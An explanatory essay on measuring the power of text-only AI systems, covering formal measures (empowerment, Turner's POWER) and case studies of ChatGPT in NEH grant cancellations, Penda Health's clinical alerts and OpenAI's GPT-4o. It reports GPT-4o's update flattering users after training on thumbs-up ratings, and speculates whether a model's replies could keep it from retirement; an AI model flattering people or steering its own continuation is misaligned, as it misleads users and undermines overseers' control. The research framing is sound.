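# Text-only AI systems with large real-world influence: when the number of options and the amount of power diverge

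## What "options" and "power" mean for a system that only writes

A text-only AI system outputs only text shown to people. It has no tools, accounts or devices of its own, whereas an agent with tools can also run code, send a payment or delete a file without waiting for a person to act on its words. Most text-only systems today are large language models, which learn how to continue a text by training on huge collections of writing. Companies then train them further to answer questions. Some text-only systems write essays on request, while others return a score, a label or a single word such as "yes".

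AI risk researchers want to know how much power a system has, partly because a system with little power seems to need less guarding. Some formal measures of power are based on how wide a range of futures an agent can bring about. Officials, doctors and companies act on what text-only systems write, and sometimes one word settles what they do, even though such a system seems likely to score low on these measures because it has only one way of acting on the world. Whether a short list of outputs means little power depends on what counts as an option and what "power" means, and neither is obvious for a system that only writes.

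### Markov decision processes

Formal work on power in AI often starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of choice over time. An MDP has five parts. The states are complete descriptions of the modelled world at one moment. The actions are the things an agent, or decision-maker, can do. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later.

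Suppose an engineer asks a text-only system whether a bridge is fit to open, and the system can answer only "yes" or "no". The model has three states: waiting for the answer, bridge open, and bridge closed. The engineer usually follows the answer, so the bridge opens with probability 0.8 after "yes" and 0.2 after "no". Once open or closed, it stays that way. Each day with an open bridge earns a reward of 1, every other day earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Rewards start one day after the answer, so a bridge that opens is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. "Yes" is therefore worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, and "no" is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state, and the best policy here is to say "yes". This is true even if the bridge is about to collapse, because the model doesn't include the bridge's condition.

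The modeller chooses the reward, and nothing in the example requires the system to want an open bridge. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from an MDP with no reward function so that they can study how an agent would fare under many different ones.

The engineer, too, is in the model only because someone put her there, and researchers who train language models usually leave her out. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on these models and describes an older and a newer style. In the older style, the state is a single prompt, the action is a whole reply, and the episode ends after that reply. Applied to the bridge example, this leaves a question, an answer and a score for the answer, but no bridge. The simplification is reasonable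 for training, because the trainers want better answers and have no bridge to observe.

In the newer style the agent chooses from text and also from tool actions, and the survey defines text as output for people or machines to interpret "without directly altering the external state". A little further on, the word "directly" drops out, and text simply leaves the environment's state alone. That one word matters a good deal. It is true by definition that a text-only system doesn't open bridges directly. It is false that its words leave the world as it was, at least once an engineer has read them and acted. (The survey's equation for the next state does take text actions as an input, so the mathematics has room for the engineer even though the prose does not.)

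### How many actions a writing system has

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) counts 100,277 tokens in the public vocabulary files for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 200,019 in those for its successor, GPT-4o; some small models have only 32,000. The round figure of 100,000 is close to the size of the GPT-4 vocabulary, which *The African Language Tax* (2026) labels "legacy", but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

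The number of actions a text-only model has depends on what counts as an action. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes the two definitions that researchers commonly use. In a token-level Markov decision process (MDP), each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and each transition appends the new token. The model has about 100,000 actions at every step. In a response-level MDP, the whole reply is one action, the state is the prompt alone, and the episode ends after one step. If replies are exactly 100 tokens long, the model has 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible actions.

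Both descriptions fit the same model writing the same words. *ArCHer* (2024), a paper on training language models over many turns of conversation, constructs a token-level Markov decision process from an utterance-level one so that the two are equivalent for any policy that writes token by token. Switching between the descriptions changes the number of actions by a factor of 10^495 but doesn't change how well the policy does.

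The larger number is not a sign of enormous power. Nearly all of the 10^500 strings are gibberish, and a vast number of the rest differ only by a comma. The move from GPT-4's vocabulary to GPT-4o's multiplied the count of 100-token strings by about 10^30, but this doesn't imply that GPT-4o was 10^30 times as powerful. All the replies about the bridge might fall into two groups if sorted by what the engineer would do after reading them.

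A system restricted to "yes" and "no" has two options for any one question. If it answers many questions, it also has a policy, the rule that determines which answer it gives to each question. The number of possible policies doubles with each added question. Turner and colleagues define the set of deterministic policies as all the ways of assigning one action to each state. With two answers and ten different questions, there are 2^10 = 1,024 policies. With 1,661 questions there are more than 10^500, which exceeds the number of possible 100-token replies.

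Training and the operator, rather than any single answer, select a system's policy. The operator is the company that runs the system and can change it for everyone at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example. On April 24, 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of users' conversations. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Described at this level, the choice had two options, keep the update or withdraw it, and either one would shape an enormous number of later replies.

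| What counts as one action | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| One token | about 100,000 (about 200,000 in newer vocabularies) |
| One reply of 100 tokens | about 10^500 |
| One answer, "yes" or "no" | 2 |
| One policy for 1,661 yes-or-no questions | more than 10^500 |
| One operator's decision to keep or withdraw an update | 2 |

The number of options depends on the level of description, and it doesn't track the consequences. The last row has the smallest number in the table and very likely the largest effect. OpenAI's staff made that choice, not the model, so a level of description has to include the boundary of the system as well as its actions and states. In every row, the effects arrive through one channel, words on a screen. "A small action space" is a fair description of that channel, but as a claim about the number of options it is true at some levels and false at others.

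Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that the count of a system's options is not a matter of taste. Critics had told him that his theorems depend on arbitrary modelling. In the video game Pac-Man, they asked, why not treat the "game over" screen as 5 googolplex secretly different states, so that most goals would favour dying at once to reach them? Turner replies that the program's encodings, the form in which it receives states and sends out actions, determine the model together with the dynamics of the task. The googolplex claim is false as a description of those encodings.

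This seems right for the actions of a text-only system. If the surrounding software accepts only two words, there are two actions per question, however many others we can imagine. But Turner's argument requires that what the agent sees next depend only on what it sees and does now. A game of Pac-Man can meet that condition, but a conversation often can't. The engineer may open the bridge and return three weeks later with another question, or never return, and the text doesn't record what happened in between. Turner thinks his point extends to models in which the agent sees only part of the world, and perhaps it does. But someone still has to decide how much of the world beyond the text to include in the state, and the encodings don't determine that.

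### Influence and power

Influence means any difference, intended or not, that a system's output makes to what people believe or do. It is separate from the number of options. With the obliging engineer, switching the answer from "no" to "yes" raises the chance of an open bridge from 0.2 to 0.8. If she is replaced by a colleague who never reads the answer and opens the bridge half the time, the system still has two options but has no influence on the bridge.

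A system can also affect what happens when it has only one option, and so no choice. Suppose a fault leaves it stuck on "yes", and the first engineer would open the bridge with probability 0.5 if she had no answer. The system's "yes" still raises that probability to 0.8.

People will disagree about whether the stuck system, which has only one possible output, has power, partly because they disagree about what the word means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, social and political theorists often regard power as an "essentially contested" concept, roughly one whose meaning people keep disputing even when they agree on the facts. Still, most accounts treat power as a capacity, something an agent can have without using it, whereas influence is a difference that output actually makes. Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve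 a range of goals, and by that standard the stuck system has none. Someone who cares mainly about effects on other people might say that it has a little. A third person might say that the power lies instead with whoever installed the system and told the engineer to consult it.

### Same outputs, different consequences

Two copies of one language model can be used differently. One might write replies that a few laboratory testers read and throw away, while the other answers the public. The copies share a vocabulary, and either can write any reply the other can, so every count in the table's first three rows is the same for both.

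Although these systems only write, their answers can have large effects. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had close to 1 billion weekly users; OpenAI had given a figure of more than 900 million. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and concluded that much of the product's economic value comes from supporting decisions. According to a United Nations University summary of the study, 49% of messages ask for advice or information, and 40% ask for a piece of work such as a draft.

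ChatGPT is not purely text-only, since it can also search the web and use other tools. These figures also measure only reach, meaning how many people see a system's answers and how many decisions those answers enter. It is much harder to find out how many people acted differently as a result. Still, it would be surprising if the public copy made no more difference to the world than the laboratory copy, and a measure that looks only at what the model can emit has to give both the same score. This leaves open what a measure of power should count instead of, or in addition to, the model's possible outputs.

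There are four competing views of what power means for a system that only writes. The first defines power as the range of states the system can reach. Turner and colleagues' POWER averages the best an agent could do over many possible goals, and *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions carry into later states. The second view keeps measures of this kind but includes in each state what people believe and do after reading the answer. The third measures power by changes in people's behavior rather than by reachable states, comparing how a population behaves under one version of a system with how it behaves under another. The fourth holds that the power belongs not to the system but to those who use its answers, such as the official who acts on a "yes" or the company that decides whose questions the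 system will answer.

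## Three text-only systems and the decisions they shaped

Text-only systems played a part in three sets of decisions in 2025 and 2026. US officials consulted ChatGPT while deciding which humanities grants to cancel. Clinicians in Nairobi read a model's comments on their notes while they treated patients. OpenAI had to decide, more than once, whether to keep offering a model that some of its users had grown very fond of. In each case it is fairly easy to find out what the system could emit and who read it. The counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened with a different answer or no answer, is harder to establish because normally nobody can observe the alternative.

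### Grant reviews at the National Endowment for the Humanities

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives, documentaries and similar work. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity, and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021, under President Biden, as high, medium, low or N/A for its connection with DEI and a few related subjects. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They were officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office Trump had created that year, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

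Colleen McMahon, the federal judge who heard the lawsuits that followed, describes the process in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant that staff had rated "N/A" and asked each time, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual reply of under 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No.", so the system could give one of two verdicts and about a line of explanation. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

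Some of the "Yes" answers are hard to defend. One was for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. Another was for a project to digitize flap books, old books with paper layers that readers lift, on the grounds that it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. The question alone might also explain the answers, because almost any humanities project can, with a little effort, be related "at all" to DEI. Asking the model a more neutral question about the same descriptions would help separate the two explanations.

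According to *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), which the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and its fellow plaintiffs filed, Fox put 1,162 grants to ChatGPT. He marked 1,057 grants as DEI after combining ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. That total includes every grant the staff flagged, so ChatGPT must have flagged fewer. The court documents therefore don't support the reported figure that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants. The 1,163 is probably just the number of the last spreadsheet row, since the grant descriptions fill rows 2 to 1,163.

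The plaintiffs also mention about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, which allows a rough estimate of how much lower. If these are the grants that received a "No", then about 760 of the 1,162, or roughly two-thirds, received a "Yes". That leaves about 300 that the staff flagged themselves. The estimate is consistent with McMahon's count of 1,477 grants on DOGE's "to cancel" lists, since 1,162 plus 300 is close to that total.

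DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Fox and Cavanaugh went back to the 400 or so grants marked "No" and, according to Cavanaugh's testimony, presumed that they were wasteful unless they "aligned" with the new administration. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years kept their funding. Even if all of those had been marked "No", about nine in ten of the grants with that answer still lost their funding.

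A "Yes" seems to have been slightly worse for a grant than a "No". NEH's leaders could propose that DOGE remove grants from the list, but not if the grants related to DEI. So a grant with a "Yes" had almost no chance of survival, while one with a "No" had at most a one in ten chance. In the earlier example of the engineer and the bridge, switching the answer changed the probability of an open bridge by 60 percentage points. Here the gap is about 10 points, and even that probably overstates the answer's effect, because the survivors were mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson, which the officials would presumably have wanted to keep whatever ChatGPT wrote.

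There is other evidence that the decision came before ChatGPT's answers. Fox had already run a keyword search for terms such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On March 12, the day the two men first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent over a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million still unspent, which he presumed the government could claw back. Michael McDonald, then the agency's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. Someone who asks why a grant relates to DEI, rather than whether it does, has no use for the answer that it doesn't.

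On this evidence, ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for a decision that the officials had already made, and those reasons had little effect. Fox pasted them into the spreadsheet that he gave to McDonald, who didn't know where they had come from. On April 1 McDonald used them to argue for sparing grants, writing that DOGE should let a project continue wherever the stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The letters that Fox then sent to grant holders cited the president's agenda in standard wording and gave no individual reasons. They carried McDonald's name, which Fox had typed.

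McDonald's email and ChatGPT's replies were both text, and McDonald formally had far more authority. Yet DOGE rejected the email and copied ChatGPT's replies into its spreadsheet word for word. This seems to be because the two readers were looking for different things, which a list of what either writer could have written wouldn't show.

ChatGPT's answers may have mattered a good deal for a week or two, until a broader presumption against all Biden-era grants made them nearly redundant. Adam Wolfson, another NEH official, testified that the review began with grants related to DEI, and that only later did Fox and Cavanaugh make clear that they also wanted to cut grants that didn't fit the administration's priorities. If the review had stopped at DEI, about 760 grants that staff had cleared would have lost their money after a "Yes", and about 400 would have kept it after a "No". McMahon also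 lists the ChatGPT rationales among the means DOGE used to select grants. ACLS (2026) goes further in a public summary and says ChatGPT's list replaced the staff's list, although the court filings describe a combination of the two.

It is also unclear how much would have changed if Fox had not used ChatGPT. He would probably have flagged many of the same projects, because he had his keyword list and testified that he considered any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion to be DEI. He might have missed the grants for the flap books and the history of plastics, but they would then have been added to the 400 that DOGE presumed to be wasteful.

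One of the cancelled grants was $60,000 for a book by Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. She said that NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it, and that DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before it was due to start. McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations in 2025. On May 7, 2026, she ruled that they were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them, and she rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. Her order permanently bars the administration from terminating the grants. The Associated Press reported that day (via WTOP) that it was unclear whether the government planned to appeal.

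### Written advice to clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of the patients and treat everything from colds to chronic disease. Penda's first AI tool commented on a visit only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version, AI Consult, that runs automatically.

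Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the clinic's record software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model can only write text, and it returns a color, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concerns. For yellow, the software shows a bell that the clinician can click or ignore. For red, it opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she continues, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

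WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that on any other day she would have missed it. She may well be right, but a clinician's guess about what she would have done is weak evidence, and Penda could collect better evidence.

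Penda gave AI Consult to only half of its clinicians, assigning them at random within each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 15 clinics between January 30 and April 18, 2025. The analysis included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For the 49, the tool ran in what Penda called shadow mode, in which the model read their notes and produced alerts as usual, but the software logged the alerts without displaying them. Both groups had the same model with the same possible outputs, and the main difference was whether clinicians could see those outputs.

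The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. The count of consenting patients' visits, minus those handled by clinicians from both groups, is also 39,579, so the lower figure is probably right. The difference is too small to affect the results.

A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated the quality of each part of the visit from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counting as an error. In the main period, which began on March 1, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Korom and colleagues also report one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the diagnostic error rate fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and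 the treatment error rate from about 57% to 49%. The improvement is substantial, but the physicians still judged that about half of the visits with the tool contained a treatment error.

The tool made much less difference in its first month, when treatment errors were only 4% less common in the group that could see the alerts and the confidence interval included zero. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts were doing little more about them than clinicians who couldn't. This worried Penda's managers, who had reviewed the alerts and thought most of them were good. They appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told each one how their record compared with others'. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% in the group with the tool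 and stayed at 40% in the other.

The model, GPT-4o, was the same throughout, but its influence on treatment grew a great deal within weeks. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the prompts and fixed a fault that had made the alerts arrive too late. These changes and the managers probably both contributed to the growth. The number of outputs the model could choose between can't explain it.

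The alerts also seem to have affected what clinicians decided before an alert appeared. Over the study, the share of visits in which the *first* response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45% to 50% among the rest. Korom and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. If so, the system also influenced some visits in which it wrote only "green".

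A less flattering explanation is that clinicians had learned to write the kind of notes the model rates well. The physicians who judged the care saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, and the largest improvement was in the history section, where errors fell by 32%. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now wrote down the answers would appear to have improved. Better note-taking can't easily explain everything, since physicians also found fewer wrong medications in the group with the tool. But it makes the 16% and 13% somewhat less certain as estimates of changes in care than as estimates of changes in the notes. The physicians also often disagreed with one another about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its staff are among the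 authors.

Patients' health is a better test, but the evidence is inconclusive. Eight days after a visit, Penda phoned patients to ask how they felt. In the group whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered the phone. Patients' reports also have a weakness as a measure of good care, because people may like to leave a clinic with medicine even when it is inappropriate. Korom and colleagues found that patients whose clinicians had prescribed inappropriate medicines, according to the raters, were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%, against 12% after appropriate prescriptions).

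Two patients died in cases that Penda's staff reported and reviewed. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The model produced several red alerts recommending a closer look at the patient's heart and lungs, but the software hid them all. The other was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen. The alerts recommended giving oxygen, but this was early in the first month, when the pop-ups were unreliable, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers thought acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths. They found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

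A later trial measured patient outcomes directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of 9,691 patients in 16 clinics between April and July 2025, with 52 clinical officers randomly assigned to use the tool and 51 to work without it. An expert panel judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians with the tool again made better decisions, but patients' short-term outcomes didn't change significantly.

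WEMU reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but there were so few failures in either group that this is compatible with no effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients, roughly 14 times as many as the trial had. Failures are rare because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. A system can therefore change thousands of decisions in ways that physicians approve of and still have an effect on health that is too small to measure.

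### GPT-4o and OpenAI's decisions about it

AI Consult ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). In ChatGPT, the same model could write almost anything members of the public asked for, and their opinions of its replies repeatedly affected what OpenAI did with the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it days later. The company later explained that it had added a reward signal to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies to accurate ones, so this probably pushed the model towards flattery. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off.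 None of the tests that OpenAI relied on for the launch measured flattery specifically. The company sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The model's text affected OpenAI's choices at two points. Users rated the replies, and OpenAI trained the model on the ratings. Then other users liked the new model's replies, and OpenAI took this as a reason to launch. At each point a more flattering reply had a better chance of approval, and approval made more flattery likely. (Penda's patients, who were less likely to go elsewhere after an inappropriate prescription, suggest that satisfaction is an unreliable guide in medicine too.) The model didn't need to know about the launch decision or want a particular result. Training by reward strengthens whatever tendencies earn the reward, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was planning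 anything.

The influence also ran the other way, since the same trait that helped the update through a small test then got it withdrawn.

The users' attachment had a more visible effect after August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote about GPT-4o as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and within a week they had it back.

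The timing leaves little doubt that the protest changed OpenAI's mind, but it is harder to say how much of the protest was due to what GPT-4o wrote. The company had given no notice, and some subscribers mainly wanted to finish work they had built around a familiar tool. They might have complained about losing any model. OpenAI later said that the people who asked for GPT-4o needed more time to move their work to newer models, and that they also preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. This preference concerns the model's text, and OpenAI thought it important enough to change the personality of later models in response.

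The reprieve ended on February 13, 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had announced the plan in January and went ahead despite another round of protest. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the demand, because people on the free version could no longer choose it. Still, users' attachment to the model had a limited effect. It kept GPT-4o available to paying users for about six months longer than OpenAI had intended and led the company to make its successors somewhat warmer.

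In a loose sense, GPT-4o's replies kept it available for six months, but OpenAI's posts contain no evidence that the model aimed at its return. Such evidence might show, for example, that it encouraged users to lobby OpenAI more often when a retirement was near. The model didn't need this aim for its replies to influence OpenAI, the one organization that could switch it off.

The quality of the evidence about what would have happened otherwise differs a good deal between the three cases:

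| Case | What the system could emit | Who read it | What was at stake | Evidence about what would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEH grant reviews | "Yes" or "No", with a reason; under 120 characters in all | Two DOGE officials, then NEH's acting chairman | More than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million | Indirect. Most grants with a "No" also lost their funding, which suggests a small effect, but there was no comparison group |
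| AI Consult | Green, yellow or red, with a reason and a suggested action | Clinical officers in Nairobi | Diagnosis and treatment in about 39,600 visits | Strong for clinicians' recorded decisions, because of random assignment and hidden alerts. Inconclusive for patients' health |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Almost any text | The public and, through ratings and protests, OpenAI | Which model a very large number of people could use, and how it treated them | Moderate. The timing of the August reversal points to the protest, but the share due to the model's text is uncertain |

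## The view that power is the range of states a system can reach

On this view, an agent's power is the range of futures it could bring about, and a researcher can measure that power without knowing which future the agent would choose. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) compares most people's preference for owning a corkscrew, even when they have no bottle to open, with preferring to be rich rather than poor, healthy rather than sick, and free rather than imprisoned. In each case, the better position prepares a person for more of what she might later want to do.

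Measuring power without relying on the agent's goals is an advantage when the agent is an AI system, because we would have to guess those goals. Nobody can determine a language model's goals from its code, and it is debatable whether GPT-4o had any when it flattered its users.

### Empowerment

The best-known measure of this kind comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in an earlier paper also titled *Empowerment*. They observed that a bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher social status and a person with more money in the bank, and suggested that all three benefit because they have more options. In the board game Othello, strategy improved when players began counting the moves each position left open.

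Counting actions isn't quite enough to measure power, because two actions can have the same result. A reader who turns a page ends up in the same place whether she uses her left hand or her right. The same action can also have different results on different occasions.

Klyubin and colleagues therefore turned to information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. They treat the agent's actions as the message sent and the state some time later as the message received. The mutual information between the two is how much the later state reveals, on average, about the agent's actions. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

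The mutual information between an agent's actions and later states depends partly on the agent's habits. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing, even if the agent could have done something else. To capture what the agent could do, Klyubin and colleagues define its empowerment as the highest mutual information that any pattern of choices would produce. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to later states.

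The system that tells an engineer "yes" or "no" about opening a bridge would have 1 bit of empowerment over the bridge if she always followed its answer, because the state of the bridge would show exactly what the system had written. She actually follows it four times in five, so an open bridge is good but imperfect evidence of a "yes", and the system's empowerment falls to about 0.28 bits. With her colleague, who never reads the answer, it is 0. Empowerment seems to rank these three cases correctly.

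The number of available actions sets an upper bound on empowerment. An agent that takes T actions in a row, each from a set A with |A| members, has |A|^T possible sequences. The later state can't contain more information about the actions than which sequence the agent chose, so empowerment is at most T·log2|A| bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the same bound for a broader version of empowerment, in which the agent sees each result before choosing its next action and the whole series of states counts, not just the last one.

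A yes-or-no system therefore can't have more than 1 bit of empowerment per answer, however much depends on the answer. A 100-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a ceiling of about 1,661 bits, the same as 1,661 yes-or-no answers. This limit is probably the most precise version of the idea that a small action space means little power.

The world can keep an agent's empowerment below the ceiling but can't raise it above. In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures, because without noise the agent transmits the most information by making every distinguishable result equally likely. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives this result for an agent's final sensor readings, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give it for whole trajectories. If the state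 records the bridge and not the text, and each of the 10^500 possible replies leads the engineer either to open the bridge or to close it, the system has two distinguishable futures and 1 bit of empowerment.

An experiment by Klyubin and colleagues also shows that extra actions needn't increase empowerment. They placed a simulated agent on a grid with a signal source, gave it a sensor with 16 possible readings, and used an evolutionary search to find the set of up to ten available moves that gave it the most empowerment over four steps. Near the source, four moves were enough for 4 bits, the most a sensor with 16 readings can register. At the three starting points farthest away, the agent couldn't travel far enough to change the reading much, and the best sets had two or three moves and gave about 2.8 bits.

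The sensor appears in the experiment because the original definition counts only the effects that an agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the result, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe empowerment as the options "available and visible" to an organism. They wanted a measure that could guide an animal's behavior, which effects the animal never notices can't do.

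The restriction makes much less sense for judging risk. If the engineer never tells the system what she did, its empowerment over the bridge is 0 by the original definition, even if she obeys it every time. Salge and colleagues describe zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, which poorly describes a system that decides which bridges open. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring effects on the world itself, as in the calculation of 0.28 bits above, but they must then decide which parts of the world to include.

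### POWER

Empowerment treats all distinguishable futures alike, however much or little an agent might care about the difference between them. POWER takes such differences into account by averaging over many goals. Turner and colleagues define it as:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would earn from there. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over an endless future into a kind of average per step. Without this factor, the result would usually grow indefinitely as γ approached 1.

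In Turner and colleagues' small example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent at a dead end stays there forever and collects the same reward at every step, so its POWER is the average of one random number, 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is for good or move to a second state and stay there, it will choose the state with the higher reward, so its POWER is the average of the higher of two random numbers, 2/3. (The higher number is below x with probability x², which makes the average 1 − 1/3.) If the second state always sends the agent straight back, the agent can collect that state's reward at most every other step. Its POWER is then between 1/2 and 2/3, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

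The bridge system has a POWER of 0.6 under the same assumptions. It can always give the answer that favors the better outcome, and the engineer then produces that outcome with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.2. The better outcome has an average reward of 2/3 and the worse one 1/3, so POWER is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. It would be 2/3 if the engineer always followed the answer and 1/2 if the engineer never read it.

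Each additional lasting choice adds less POWER than the one before. An agent that can immediately move to any of n states and stay there has a POWER of n/(n + 1), so the hundredth choice adds only about 0.0001.

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment for two main reasons. One is that empowerment requires the researcher to choose how many steps ahead to look, and the result may depend on that choice. For example, a courier travels from a depot to one of two houses and must return before going out again. After one, three or five trips she could be at either house, so her empowerment is 1 bit. After two, four or six trips she is always at the depot, so it is 0. Her empowerment keeps alternating between these values however far ahead the researcher looks, whereas her POWER at the depot converges to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

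The other reason is that standard empowerment depends only on where the agent ends up. Suppose a traveler can change trains in Lyon or Geneva on her way to Rome or Naples. On one railway each stop connects to a different destination, and on another each stop connects to both. On either railway she has two possible locations after the first train and two after the second, so her empowerment is 1 bit each time. But only the second railway lets her choose the stop and the destination separately, which gives her more POWER for most sets of rewards.

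Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment that covers whole trajectories might fix this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use such a version, and it gives the traveler 1 bit on the first railway and 2 bits on the second. So the objection about endpoints doesn't apply to the newer measure, although someone still has to choose the horizon.

POWER has its own weakness, which Turner and colleagues describe in an appendix. It assumes the agent would find the best policy for every goal. A lottery player could follow a policy that picks the winning ticket, but it would be strange to say she has the power to win. This assumption could matter a good deal for a language model. One of its 10^500 possible replies might persuade even a very stubborn engineer to open the bridge, but the model would have to find that reply.

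They therefore offer a second version of POWER, based on the policies that the agent would actually come up with. Their example has five lasting outcomes, two of which can each be reached only by one particular action in an astronomically long list. If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 if it finds all five. The increase comes entirely from the agent's knowledge, since its list of actions stays the same.

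### What the power-seeking theorems compare

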